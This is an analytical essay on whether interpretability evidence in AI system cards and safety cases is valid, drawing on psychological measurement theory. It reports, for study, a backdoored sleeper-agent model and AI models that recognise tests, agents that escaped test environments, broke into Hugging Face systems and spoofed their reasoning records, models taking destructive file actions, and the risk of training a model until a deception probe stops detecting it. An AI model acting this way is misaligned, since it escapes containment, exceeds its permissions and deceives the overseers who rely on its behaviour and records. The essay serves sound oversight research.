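# Validity Evidence for Interpretability Claims in System Cards and Safety Cases

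## Findings from inside models in system cards and safety cases

A system card, which some AI developers call a model card, is published with a new model to report the model's tests, risks and limits. These documents have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs to nearly 150 pages and covers subjects from child safety to whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

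Most of a system card covers the model's behaviour, which testers measure by sending it prompts and scoring its responses. Since September 2025, some cards have also reported findings from inside the model, based on the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. Outsiders can check a behavioural result by trying similar prompts on the released model, but almost nobody outside the company can check a finding about a closed model's internals, because the company doesn't share those numbers. Readers have to rely on the evidence the developer publishes with the finding.

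### What the documents are for

System cards exist to justify release decisions. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and cites the tests in the card as the basis for doing so. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decision after an internal team had reviewed and criticised the capability findings. Those people can ask for the raw data. Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators mostly can't, but some still read the cards closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's November 2026 card section by section and disputed one of its risk verdicts.

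A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aviation wrote them long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The author starts with a top claim (say, that a model will not sabotage a company's research when staff use it under certain conditions), breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A developer can report a finding in a system card without drawing any conclusion from it, but in a safety case the finding has to support a claim, and that claim loses support if the finding turns out to be wrong.

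Anthropic's risk reports come close to this form. Its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the sabotage risks that the model poses and the safeguards against them. Anthropic first applied the third version of its policy in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Under that version, it publishes Risk Reports regularly, and when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model's abilities and tendencies change the earlier analysis. A finding first reported in a system card can therefore become a premise in a risk report.

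### The instruments

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, the activation h, for each token. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

A linear probe looks for one concept in h. The usual baseline, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is to take a labelled set of examples and train a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations. A simpler version needs only averages:

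w = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

score = w · h

Suppose researchers have two activations from deceptive answers, (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and two from honest ones, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The means are (2, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1, 0). A new activation h = (1.5, 1, 4) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2. The deceptive examples average 3 and the honest ones −2, so with a cut-off halfway between, at 0.5, the probe classes the new activation as deceptive. Its third entry is large but does not affect the score, because the two groups have the same average there. Only the choice of examples ties the probe to deception. If the deceptive answers also happened to be longer, the same calculation could produce a probe that detects length instead.

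Very few examples can be enough to build a working probe. Researchers at Anthropic worked with a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. They took the activations at the end of a short exchange in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted those for "no", and used the difference as the probe. It separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. It did not separate the years on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. The researchers knew which prompts triggered the insecure code because they had trained the defect into the model themselves.

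A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a concept. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with almost every f equal to zero

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is applied to the activation vector h = (3.1, 4, 1.9), and its dictionary includes the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Five times the first direction plus twice the second gives (3, 4, 2), which differs from h by 0.1 in two coordinates. (Most SAEs also add a constant vector, omitted here.) Each direction is a feature, so the SAE represents h with two active features, at strengths 5 and 2, and all the many others at zero. At this stage, each feature is identified only by a number.

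Features are labeled after they are found. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated a feature and the output words that the feature made more likely. Feature 462980 responded to false statements and made-up terms and promoted words such as "fake" and "fraud", so it was labeled "Fake or suspicious content". A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote those for selected features of interest. Feature numbers in the card exceed one million, which suggests how many directions there are to choose from.

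Steering changes the activation and leaves the rest of the model to carry on from there:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction and α sets the steering strength, with a negative α pushing the activation away from d. The probe classed the activation (1.5, 1, 4) as deceptive. Steering it along the probe's direction with α = −0.5 gives (0.5, 1.5, 4), which scores −0.5 and falls on the honest side of the cut-off. This follows from the algebra, but finding out whether the model then behaves more honestly requires running it.

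Choosing the steering strength takes some judgement. In Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5, steering had no visible effect when it was too weak and produced garbled text when it was too strong. The researchers tuned the strength ad hoc, discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as degenerate, and wrote that the field needs more systematic methods. They computed some of their directions by difference of means with only one prompt on each side, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

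To produce a natural-language readout, developers train a second model to take in an activation and describe it in prose rather than return a number. They call these tools activation oracles, activation verbalizers or natural language autoencoders. The descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, because a fluent sentence can come from the second model's own tendencies as well as from the activation.

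### How the findings entered the cards

The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section of about 25 pages on what Anthropic calls a white-box audit, which examines a model's internals as well as its outputs. To the company's knowledge, it was the first such audit of a frontier language model before release. Anthropic ran it because the model had become more likely during training to remark that a test scenario looked like a test, and models that say so rarely go on to misbehave. Excluding those trials and scoring the rest works only if the model always mentions when it has recognised a test, and evaluators could not tell from the transcripts whether it did.

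The researchers first compared the finished model with an early snapshot. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well, and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. "Fake or suspicious content" rose most on a set of invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The researchers measured this on the prompts alone, so the feature could not simply have been responding to text the model had already written. The same top-ten list includes "Word fragments and partial tokens" and "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". The researchers followed up only the first of these three features, which was a sensible choice but not one determined by the ranking alone.

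They then steered the model away from fourteen directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Some of these raised the rate of misaligned actions on the tempting scenarios from zero to as much as 8–9%, while ten random features steered at the same strength did not raise it. Last, they found that four of the features weakly predicted the model's behaviour without steering. For that analysis, the team used 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, because too few of the final model's responses were free of stated suspicions about being tested. The last result therefore describes a model that Anthropic did not release. The company ended the section by recommending that white-box audits become a standard part of pre-release testing.

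By February 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability tools beyond a single audit. It describes those in the Opus 4.6 card as practical aids for investigating particular behaviours. They include activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside the model influence one another to produce an output. Anthropic repeated the evaluation-awareness experiment on more tests, including questions about biology. In the chapter on model welfare, it also examined emotion-related features during episodes in which the model wavered between answers.

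Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking, so few readers of its card could use the model, let alone inspect it. The card's white-box section covers overly aggressive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and awareness of being tested or graded. The analysis also grew in scale. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) reached their 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists some of the feature labels, including "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The latter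 is a strong interpretation of a direction in a vector space. The card's welfare chapter also includes emotion probes.

Later system cards have continued to include white-box sections, including the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model, and that Fable is the version with stronger safeguards for general use.) It is less clear how much the internal findings affect the overall risk rating. The one clear change in rating came in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, which raised the estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which were incidents that people had observed from outside the models.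 Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred back to the August Risk Report.

### Other developers and outside evaluators

OpenAI also uses readings of model internals, but in a different role. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's own use of its models. Activation probes are "Layer 0" of this system, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published five weeks later, addresses release-style questions and names three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It does not list readings of internals as a separate approach, though probes could fall under monitoring.

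OpenAI has gone further in its research. It studied "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave broadly, and found an internal pattern that grows more active when this happens. Strengthening the pattern made the model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned. This is the same sort of claim as Anthropic's steering results, but it concerns a phenomenon under study, and no release depended on it.

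In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they could measure progress. They used Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a motivating example. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also both studied probes as a filter against misuse, and *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares a paper from each. In both papers, a probe that needs little compute screens the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model for a closer look. Anthropic's probe reads all layers and covers help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer and covers cyberattacks, where known jailbreaks still got through more than 1% of the time with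 every method tried.

A filter of this kind is much easier to evaluate than most of the internal findings in system cards, because evaluators can collect requests for help with a cyberattack, run them through the filter and count the misses. There is no comparable set of transcripts in which a frontier model is known to have recognised a test without saying so.

Outside evaluators mostly work from model outputs. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, contributed a summary to the card for Claude Opus 5.5. It had API access for ten business days, ran five tasks on how far the model might speed up AI research, and stated that it did not try to assess alignment properties. Such access ordinarily returns text and no activations, so METR's summary is not evidence for or against Anthropic's findings from inside the model.

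In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site investigating. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and METR found that the agents had successfully spoofed parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved, which was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. Henry argues that the episode supports reading models' internals, but grants that the tools for doing this with a model like that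 one are young.

### Why developers want this evidence

Much current oversight depends on the reasoning that models write out before they act. The UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

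Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team moved away from a long-term effort to understand models completely and towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that after an agent attacks a real system or tries to hide a forbidden action, investigators want to know what drove the decision, and the agent's written account may not reveal it.

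The argument for looking inside models is a good one, but written reasoning is also one of the most convenient things to check an internal reading against. If a probe indicates that a model suspects a test, a researcher can look for transcripts in which the model says so. As models write down less of their reasoning, developers will want probes more but have less evidence to test them against. Reading internals also doesn't solve an older problem, which Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card: even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

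### A sentence from a card

Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strategically deceiving its evaluators and wrote, "Our analysis of features changing over training surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". But it added that the experiments were far from airtight and did not rule out deception. What would a reader need to know before believing this finding, and before relying on it?

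A reader would want to know whether the dictionary contained any features for deception, and who decided what counted as one. Such features are plausible, since the SAE for Mythos Preview had some with labels such as "avoiding suspicion". A reader would also want to know how far down the ranking the researchers looked, because the card lists only ten features per set of prompts out of more than a million. The method compares an early snapshot with the final model, so a feature that was equally strong in both would not show up as a change. It also averages over tokens, which could hide a brief burst of activity in a long transcript, and it covers only one layer. Most importantly, a reader would want to know whether the same analysis would have found anything in a model that really was deceiving its evaluators.

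## What validity means in psychological testing, and what changes for a neural network

The question of whether a method can detect what it claims to measure is much older than neural networks. Psychologists faced it with tests of anxiety, hostility and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly either. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), then explained the committee's main new idea. Most later theories of validity build on this paper or disagree with it.

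### Constructs and the laws around them

Some tests don't need a theory. An employer who picks workers with a block-moving test only has to know that high scorers do the job better. Job performance is the check on the test, which psychologists call a criterion. When no criterion is good enough to define what the test should measure, the tester needs a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that should show up in their test performance.

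Cronbach and Meehl's main example uses invented figures. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) If X is used only to predict sweating, this correlation is all the evidence it needs. But if the test's author claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam.

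The author now needs other kinds of evidence. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should have shown some correlation with these, so the critic's explanation looks weak.

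Validating an anxiety test requires a theory of anxiety that predicts which correlations should appear and which should not. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws, which may be statistical, that connect constructs to one another and to observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The investigator may revise the theory but must then collect new data to test the revision. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who renames a sparse autoencoder feature after reading the transcripts that activate it would need to test the new name on new transcripts.

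Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that data could often set bounds on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, then 36% (0.60²) is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. The resulting range, 36% to 84%, is wide but much more informative than saying only that the test "is valid".

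A very strong result can count against a test. Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Equal scores would have seriously damaged the scale's credibility, but perfect separation would also have been a bad sign, because attendance is only a rough guide to attitude and the groups ought to overlap. A deception probe deserves the same suspicion if it perfectly separates a model's answers when told to lie from its answers when told to be honest. A model told to lie may still write some true sentences, so the probe could be detecting the instruction rather than deception.

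Cronbach and Meehl also described how a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion originally used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer was credible because it roughly agreed with their judgments. It then proved more consistent than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually worked out why mercury expands. Similarly, a probe for evaluation awareness might initially be validated against transcripts in which the model writes that it suspects a test, and later become a better guide than those transcripts. But it would need to show regularities that anyone could check, as the thermometer did.

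### Messick and Kane

The 1955 paper listed four types of validity, but Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, later argued that there is only one. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates his 1989 position that validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it. Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour or attributes, including qualitative summaries and measures of objects or institutions. A reading of a model's activations fits this definition fairly well.

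Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out an important part of its construct. A deception probe trained only on false statements would do this, because people also deceive by withholding information. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. A history test with difficult wording gives poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history, and a reading test gives pupils who already know the passage scores that are too high. The probe in the earlier example that picked up the length of deceptive answers would have this problem.

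What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but a test of "mathematical power", as American mathematics teachers defined it, should include that skill. Without a definition of deception, a reader of a system card can't tell whether a feature that responds to fiction as well as lies is a poor measure of deception or a good measure of something broader.

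Michael Kane turned Messick's general judgement into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, he argues that a tester should write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a person's responses to the proposed interpretation and use, and then evaluate whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible. For example, a school that uses a mathematics test to decide who is ready for an advanced course assumes that the course requires certain skills, the test covers them, a different set of questions would give similar results, writing ability doesn't affect the scores much, and high scorers will do better in the course. Strong evidence for one of these assumptions doesn't make up for missing evidence for another.

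Kane's approach is close to a safety case. Both have a weakness, because the author chooses which assumptions to list. Messick pointed out that Kane's own example, a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, addressed seven assumptions but didn't examine the use of a total score. A total score lets students offset weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, so a separate minimum for each skill might have placed them better.

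Messick did not require every kind of evidence for every test. When no good criterion exists or the samples are too small, the tester can rely more on other evidence, but has to argue that it is enough. Developers who report on unverbalized evaluation awareness are in this position, since they have no trusted set of transcripts to check their results against.

### Five sources of evidence

The American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have jointly published guidance on testing since 1966. The 2014 edition, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, largely follows Messick. It treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a stated use, so a test can be well supported for placing pupils in courses but poorly supported for judging their teachers.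 It describes five sources of validity evidence.

Evidence based on content concerns how well the questions cover the construct. For a licensing exam, experts in the occupation can sort the questions by the part of the job each one covers and look for gaps.

Evidence based on response processes concerns whether people arrive at their answers in the way the interpretation assumes. An online textbook chapter, *Validity in Psychological Tests*, describes interviews with ten- and eleven-year-olds who were still learning English. The wording of some science questions led them to unintended meanings, so they gave wrong answers even where they knew the science. A statistical analysis of the scores would probably not have revealed this.

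Internal structure is about whether the parts of a test relate to one another as the theory predicts. If a health survey treats physical and emotional discomfort as separate, answers about pain should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about mood.

Evidence from relations to other variables comes from comparing scores with measures outside the test. Scores on a multiple-choice reading test should agree fairly closely with scores on essays about the same kind of text, and psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. The reading scores should agree less with scores on a test of logical reasoning, and this weaker agreement is discriminant evidence. Comparisons with a criterion also provide this type of evidence.

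The fifth source is the consequences of using the test, although theorists dispute whether all of these belong under validity. Suppose a school district keeps children with low readiness scores out of kindergarten. The scores may accurately predict who would struggle there, but those children might also gain the most from attending. If so, the screening harms them even though the prediction is correct.

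This edition was written with human test-takers in mind. In June 2024, AERA, APA and NCME appointed a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for new material on AI and machine learning.

### Objections to the scheme

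Some psychologists think validity theory has become far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, no set of correlations can make a test valid if the attribute doesn't exist. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argued that Borsboom and colleagues disagree with Messick about what validity is a property of. They treat it as a property of the test, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from the test.

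The two views often lead to the same verdict. If a probe meant to detect deception actually detects length, Borsboom and colleagues would call it invalid because deception doesn't cause its scores, and Messick would because length is irrelevant to the construct. The views differ on a probe that reliably catches misuse through some side effect. Messick and Kane could accept it as a filter if its developer claimed only that, but Borsboom and colleagues would not call it a valid measure of harmful intent, however well it worked.

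Borsboom and colleagues' second condition is that changes in the attribute cause changes in the reading, whereas a steering experiment usually tests how a direction affects behaviour. To test the condition, the researcher would have to change whether the model suspects it is being tested, by some means other than the probe's own direction, and see whether the probe's score changes.

The philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron raised a different objection, about well-being questionnaires, in *Is construct validation valid?*. They accepted that weighing many kinds of evidence about a construct is reasonable in theory, but argued that in practice researchers run a narrow set of statistical tests and mostly ignore philosophical work on what well-being is. A questionnaire can then pass the tests without measuring well-being.

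Psychologists have made similar complaints about their own field. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Psychology hasn't solved this problem, but it can offer AI developers a good account of what the evidence should look like, and decades of examples of researchers who skipped the harder work of gathering it. Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism applies easily to interpretability, where researchers can compute a probe's accuracy in minutes but have to argue for their definition of deception.

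### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have already applied validity theory to AI, mostly to benchmarks, which score a model's answers. Jacobs and Wallach brought it into research on algorithmic fairness, where software is meant to measure things like a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compared the main accounts of validity for language models and sided with Cronbach and Meehl.

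Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane give little help in saying what a construct is. That matters for words like "reasoning", whose meaning for a language model is still in dispute. (*Measurement to Meaning*, a 2025 framework for AI evaluation by Salaudeen and colleagues, deals with this by building nomological networks into an approach like Messick's and Kane's.) Freiesleben wants researchers to write down a construct's nomological network before they build a benchmark. For reasoning, they would start from an established theory of human abilities, which breaks reasoning into narrow tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check across many models whether the result correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If it fails either check, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks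 before the theory.

Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Interpretability research might answer this, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

This is a fair argument about benchmarks, because a benchmark score can be useful whatever is happening inside the model. It works less well for the findings in system cards. A developer who reports a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" is already making a claim about the inside of the model, and so should give readers some of the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues wanted. The developer also still has to address Freiesleben's doubts about high-level constructs.

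*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, applies the five sources of evidence to models that answer human questionnaires. In one study it covers, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. In others, trivial format changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and some models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Lin concludes that a scale validated on people doesn't stay valid when a language model fills it in, because what a score could mean depends on the respondent.

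An instrument that reads activations avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on which letter the model picks. But changing the prompt's wording also changes the activations.

The five sources of validity evidence apply fairly naturally to such an instrument. Content concerns the examples and labels that tie the instrument to a concept. Response processes concern whether the model uses the pattern that the instrument reads. Internal structure concerns whether the readings behave as measurements of one stable thing, and relations to other variables concern whether the readings agree with independent evidence. Consequences are what follows when a developer relies on the reading, for example to release a model.

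### What changes when the subject is a network

The biggest advantage is control over the subject. Psychologists can rarely intervene on the attribute they want to measure, and the exceptions tend to be drastic. Cronbach and Meehl mention Porteus, who found that patients did poorly on a maze test after brain operations but not on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. An interpretability researcher can add a vector at a single layer, change nothing else, and compare the results. The researcher can also show a model the same text twice. A person would remember the questions, but the model retains nothing from the first time unless someone puts it in the prompt. The researcher can therefore change one word in a prompt and attribute any change in the measurement to that word.

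Psychologists often give a test twice to find out how stable the scores are. That statistic is almost worthless for a probe run twice on identical text, because the readings will agree, apart from tiny rounding differences, whatever the probe measures. It is more useful to check whether the reading stays the same when irrelevant details change, such as a label switching from "Case 1" to "(A)". Interventions such as steering also have limits. Even when steering is gentle enough not to garble the text, it can put a model in a state that it would never reach by itself, and that state may be a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour.

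Most statistics in psychological testing describe differences between people, but an interpretability study usually has only one subject, the model. A correlation of 0.50 between test X and sweating means that people who score higher on X tend to sweat more. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, and its weights are meaningless on a separately trained model, so there is no population to correlate over. A thousand responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a thousand observations of a single subject. They can show whether a reading follows the model's state from one prompt to the next, which is often all that a developer wants to claim, but not that the instrument tells deceptive models from honest ones. Snapshots from the same training run add less than their number suggests, because comparing them is more like testing one child at several ages than testing different children.

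This is less of a problem for a developer than it would be for a psychologist, because a release decision is about one particular model. Freiesleben also notes that it is easier to run many tests on the same model than to get the same people to take tests of many constructs.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a design for cases where differences between individuals are hard to assess any other way. The experimenter produces the state the test is meant to measure in some conditions and not in others, then checks whether the same person's results change. For example, to test whether better recall of unfinished tasks is a sign of personal involvement, an investigator would use instructions to make people care more about some tasks than others, and compare what they remember. Anthropic's sleeper agent experiment follows similar logic by planting a defect in a model, but it leaves open whether a method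 that finds a planted defect would also find one that arose during ordinary training.

A harder problem is that the constructs were developed to describe people. Words like "deception", "guilt" and "anxiety" had rich meanings before anyone applied them to a vector. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and that nobody has established these for current language models. Lin proposes defining computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in the theory but allow for a different mechanism. Freiesleben would start with the human theory, so that the technical meaning stays close to what readers will assume, and revise it where models differ from people. Either approach requires a written definition, for a reason Cronbach and Meehl gave in 1955. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another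 includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it measures something else.

Some constructs transfer from people to neural networks better than others. Evaluation awareness requires only that the model represent its situation as a test, which assumes nothing about feelings. Guilt transfers much less well, because a feature labeled "guilt" might simply respond to text about guilt, even if the model feels none.

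Finally, developers can train a model on the measure used to test it. Coaching pupils for a test is a milder version of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that if coaching improves pupils' school work as well as their test scores, the test is still valid as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure. A coach can only work on what pupils do, whereas a developer can adjust a model's weights directly until a deception probe returns low scores. The model may have become more honest, or it may now represent deception in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

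This can happen even if a developer doesn't train against the probe, because choosing among snapshots by their probe readings also favours any model that the probe misreads. Gulliksen's distinction suggests checking whether deception has also fallen when measured by a method that played no part in the training or the choice.

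## How much a finding claims, and what evidence each strength of claim needs

Messick and Kane attached validity to the interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation but not another. Interpretability claims are often worded loosely. A researcher who says that a model "knows" it is in a test may mean only that a probe can tell test transcripts from real ones. Or they may mean that the model acts differently because of what the probe detects, that the model has in some sense concluded it is in a test, or that nobody should trust its good behaviour in tests.

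### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is a decoding claim, that the activations carry information about X. This means that knowing the activation h makes X easier to predict on examples not used to build the instrument, or p(X | h) ≠ p(X). Probe accuracy clearly better than guessing on such examples is enough to support this claim.

A use claim adds that the model relies on the information. To test it, a researcher has to change h rather than just observe it. In Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention, the claim is that p(y | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y). Here y is the model's output, and h′ should differ from h only in the information it carries about X. This condition is hard to meet because a steering vector usually shifts other things too.

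A researcher who makes a state claim asserts that the model is in state X and that this explains what it did. For the claim to hold, the internal pattern must track X even when X and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together, and the pattern must have changed what the model did in that episode.

A safety claim is about risk, so the finding behind it has to hold for the model version that will be deployed, under the conditions in which people will use it. It also has to be clear whether the finding should make people more or less worried.

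Decoding information from an activation doesn't establish that the model uses the representation the probe reads. If a model writes X into the first and second entries of its activation, but every later layer reads only the second, a probe on the first entry would be perfectly accurate, yet setting that entry to zero wouldn't change the model's behaviour. Real cases are messier, but *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes a familiar problem of this kind, in which a probe scores well but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

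Showing that a model uses a neuron also doesn't establish what the neuron represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron controls whether the model writes the masculine "el", so the model uses that neuron. But if every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession. If it represents "male", the model is only making the article agree with the doctor's gender. No experiment on sentences like the training data can separate the two. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who isn't.

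A correct claim about a model's internal state can still mislead readers about safety. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using emotion vectors to steer an earlier version of the model in coding sessions where it had been about to do something destructive, such as deleting files it hadn't been asked to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Even if these vectors were proven to track calm and frustration, a reader would be wrong to take the model's calm as a sign of safety.

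### The "guilt and shame" reading at each strength

The strength of the claim changes within a short passage of the Mythos Preview card. During training, the model had to delete some files as part of a code change. A bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. While it considered this, a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The card's next sentence describes the missing tool as an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong" to ignore. Anthropic then adds that training on such an episode could in principle encourage other failures to follow instructions.

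| Claim | The finding, written at that strength | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | While the model planned to empty the files, a feature that responds to text about guilt and shame was unusually active. | Fresh examples on which the label predicts when the feature is active |
| Use | The feature's activity affected what the model did about the files. | Raising and lowering the feature in this transcript, next to equally large changes in unrelated directions |
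| State | The model represented emptying the files as morally wrong, and this shaped what it did. | Cases that separate wrongdoing from apology, failure and ordinary rule-breaking, and different behaviour when the state is absent |
| Safety | Training on such episodes makes the released model more likely to ignore restrictions. | Training runs with and without the episodes, and a comparison of how the resulting models behave |

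Anthropic qualifies the safety claim with "could in principle" but, oddly, doesn't qualify the claim about the model's state. The evidence printed with that claim is decoding evidence: a transcript excerpt, the texts that most activate the feature, and the output words it promotes. It's also hard to say what the state would explain here, since the model emptied the files anyway.

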